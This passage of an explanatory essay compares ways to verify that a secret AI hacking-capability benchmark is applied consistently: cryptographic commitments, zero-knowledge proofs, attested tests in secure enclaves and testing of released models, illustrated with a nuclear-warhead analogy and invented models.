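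*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposed a more elaborate scheme for auditing secret records under secret rules. The scheme can run on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, so that nobody can backdate a record. A government that publishes one hash in the Federal Register every six months hardly needs a blockchain, because thousands of people and libraries keep copies.

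### Zero-knowledge proofs and nuclear warheads

When the agency opens its commitment, the public learns what the standard was but not whether the testers used it on Cedar's model. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues describe an agency that commits separately to its rule, the evidence in a case and its decision. The agency then proves that applying the rule to the evidence produces the decision, while keeping all three secret.

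That sounds impossible, but physicists have done something similar with neutrons. Under a future arms-control treaty, an inspector might want to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies. The country would not want the inspector to learn how its warheads work. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed comparing each item with a reference warhead in the following way:

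1. The country secretly preloads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If one spot in the image should receive 1,200 neutrons, for example, the country preloads 3,800, so that the total will be 5,000.
2. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
3. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds to the counts.
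4. If the two items match, every spot on both sets ends at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image.

A country with a dummy could preload one set with the dummy's negative. But if the inspector puts that set behind the reference warhead, the counts will be uneven and the country will be caught. Its chance of escaping is one in two in a single round and one in 32 over five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

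The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later compared physical objects without revealing sensitive information, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

The method shows only that two items match. If the reference is a dummy, every matching dummy will pass. Inspectors need a separate reason to think the reference is real, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile. A proof that every AI model faced the same test has the same limit, since the test could be useless.

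### The cost of proofs about AI tests

The simplest useful proof for an AI standard covers only the comparison between scores and the threshold. The agency commits to the threshold and to each model's score. It then proves that every model it classified as covered scored at or above the threshold, and that every other model scored below it. An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second. The proof would stop officials from using a threshold of 30 for Cedar and 36 for Alder. But it doesn't check whether the scores are accurate, so a tester could still record 25 for a model that breached 34 networks.

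To rule that out, the agency would have to prove that the model produced its answers, which means proving an enormous number of calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. *ZKTorch* (2025) needed 599 seconds to prove a result from GPT-2, a small and very old language model with 117 million parameters, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware.

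Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. An older system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion parameters, partly because it ran on a better graphics processor. A developer would insist on hiding the model, which Sable does not do. FlashProve, another new system, does hide it, and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model actively uses.

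At FlashProve's rate, proving each token from a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token would take about 18 milliseconds. The water-utility test allows ten attempts at each of fifty networks and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a full test could use 50 billion tokens. Proving all of them would take one graphics processor about 28 years, or 1,000 processors about ten days. That is expensive, but a government that reviews only a few models a year could afford it.

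This estimate is probably too low. FlashProve's rate comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts take more computation per token. The strongest models may also use more parameters. Published timings also call for some caution. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a method for proving how a developer trained a model, adds up timings of separate operations instead of timing a whole proof. It also reports slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared the machine.

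Other assessments are more pessimistic. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of a model's answers as still needing research and development, and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sells them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. But these papers assess proofs for everyday services, where a proof must take little enough computation to accompany routine answers, whereas an agency has to prove each test only once.

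A bigger obstacle is that these systems prove only the model's own calculations, while a complete proof of a hacking test would also have to cover the simulated networks, the hacking software and the scoring program. Some of the systems also simplify the model's calculations, so the proof may describe a slightly different model. *NanoZK* (2026) found that a crude simplification more than doubled the perplexity of small models, a measure of how badly they predict text, while a more careful method had no measurable effect.

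Anchuri and colleagues propose a shortcut that takes milliseconds. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. A checker then follows one random path backward from the model's output to its input and recomputes each value on it. If the developer has substituted a very different model, the recomputed values will almost certainly not match the committed ones. The method is less reliable than a full proof at catching subtler cheating, and it reveals some of the model's intermediate values. Cleared government staff could use it to confirm that Cedar had not swapped its model for a weaker one, but it would not convince the public.

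### Attested tests on secure hardware

Secure hardware is a more practical way to tie a result to a particular model and test. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its memory. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI safety tests. It works as follows:

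1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The attestation lets the auditor and the developer confirm that the key belongs to the right software.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
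5. It publishes an attestation in a public log, which ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

If the attestations for Alder's and Cedar's models contain the same test hash, both models faced the same tasks. If the code also includes the number of attempts, the token budget and the threshold, both models were tested under the same settings. Customers could compare the hash of the model they are using with the one in the log, so Cedar could not submit a weak model for testing and release a stronger one.

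The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At that speed, one attempt of 100 million tokens would take 20 months. Most of the delay came from running the model without a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead as small as five times on graphics processors with secure enclaves. They put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices they give ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) differ by a factor of about 48. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the full version.

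An enclave resembles the "information barriers" in older proposals for warhead inspections, where equipment measures the secret object but shows the inspector only a simple result. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems complicated and hard to certify. The same objection applies to enclaves, because everyone has to trust the chip's maker and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more chances, since breaking any one enclave could leak both the model and the test.

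The attestation also covers only what happens inside the enclave. If testers repeat a test until they get the score they want, each run will have a valid attestation, so the log must include every run. And if a tester gives Cedar's model hints, nobody will know unless the software records them.

These problems seem manageable, and an enclave would suit both developers, who do not want to hand over their models, and testers, who do not want developers to see their private tasks. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a similar system in which testers draft their questions on a mock interface, and the questions and the model are then encrypted and sent to an enclave. The paper reports no known case of an outside tester receiving a readable copy of a leading model to protect a benchmark. An agency that offered developers an enclave might therefore get access to models that they would otherwise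 keep on their own computers.

### Testing models that are already public

A much simpler check requires no cryptography. The agency runs its secret benchmark on publicly available models, publishes which ones cross the threshold, and lets outsiders compare the results with public tests. No government appears to have done this with a secret threshold, although CAISI has published comparisons that included private tasks.

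The check would show which released models the American framework covers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considers the framework's coverage of models an open question. The check would also be easy to start, because the NSA can already use a released model like any other customer, and DiMolfetta reported that its deputy director has said the agency wants access to all AI models. The NSA would still need the developer's help to switch off a closed model's refusals.

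Suppose the water-utility agency tests eight released models, and independent researchers have already scored them on a public hacking test:

| Invented model | Public hacking test | Secret benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 91% | Crossed |
| Fir | 84% | Crossed |
| Hazel | 77% | Crossed |
| Larch | 70% | Not crossed |
| Maple | 64% | Crossed |
| Oak | 52% | Not crossed |
| Pine | 38% | Not crossed |
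| Rowan | 21% | Not crossed |

There are 16 ways to pair a model that crossed with one that did not, and in 15 of them the model that crossed has the higher public score. If the secret results were unrelated to hacking skill, agreement at least this close would occur in 2 of the 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, or 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the secret benchmark measures hacking skill.

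Larch and Maple are the exception. Larch's developer may have trained it on the public test, or Maple may be unusually good at attacking utilities. The agency may also have favored Larch's developer. Both models are public, so researchers could test them on new tasks. An overseer with a security clearance could also read the two test logs.

The table does not reveal the tasks or the number 30, but it does leak some information. A developer whose unreleased model scores 45% on the public test can infer that the model is probably not covered, while a score of 80% would suggest that it is. If the agency adds more models every year, the range of scores that leaves developers unsure will shrink. A spy who knows that Maple is good at attacking a certain kind of control software might also guess that the benchmark includes that software. Criminals would learn which four models are best for attacking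 utilities, though they could already infer most of that from the public scores.

A dishonest agency could fake this check by copying the public ranking and choosing a cutoff in the middle. It could also test public models with one benchmark and unreleased models with another. Attestations with the same test hash for both groups would make either trick much harder.

### What the methods can establish

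| Method | The standard was fixed in advance | The same standard for every developer | The standard measures the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Yes, once someone opens it | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about scores | Only with a dated commitment | The same threshold, but the scores may be false | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole test | Only with a dated commitment | Yes, but nobody can yet produce one for a realistic hacking test | No |
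| Attested test on secure hardware | Yes, if the log shows the test's hash before the model arrives | Yes, if the chip is secure and the log includes every run | No |
| Test of released models | No | Some evidence | Some evidence |

None of these methods shows that officials chose a good threshold. An agency with a foolish threshold of 49 networks out of 50 could still commit to it, prove that it applied the same threshold to everyone and publish a perfect set of attestations. Kroll and colleagues write that their own methods can show that an agency applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule is good policy. In her reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) adds that even a carefully designed process can produce biased results, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code.

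Testing released models could at least expose an absurd threshold. If criminals had already used Larch to break into a water utility, the public would have good reason to think that a threshold Larch did not cross was too lenient. But such tests could not show whether the threshold should be 30 networks or 20, because that is a policy decision about how much risk to accept.
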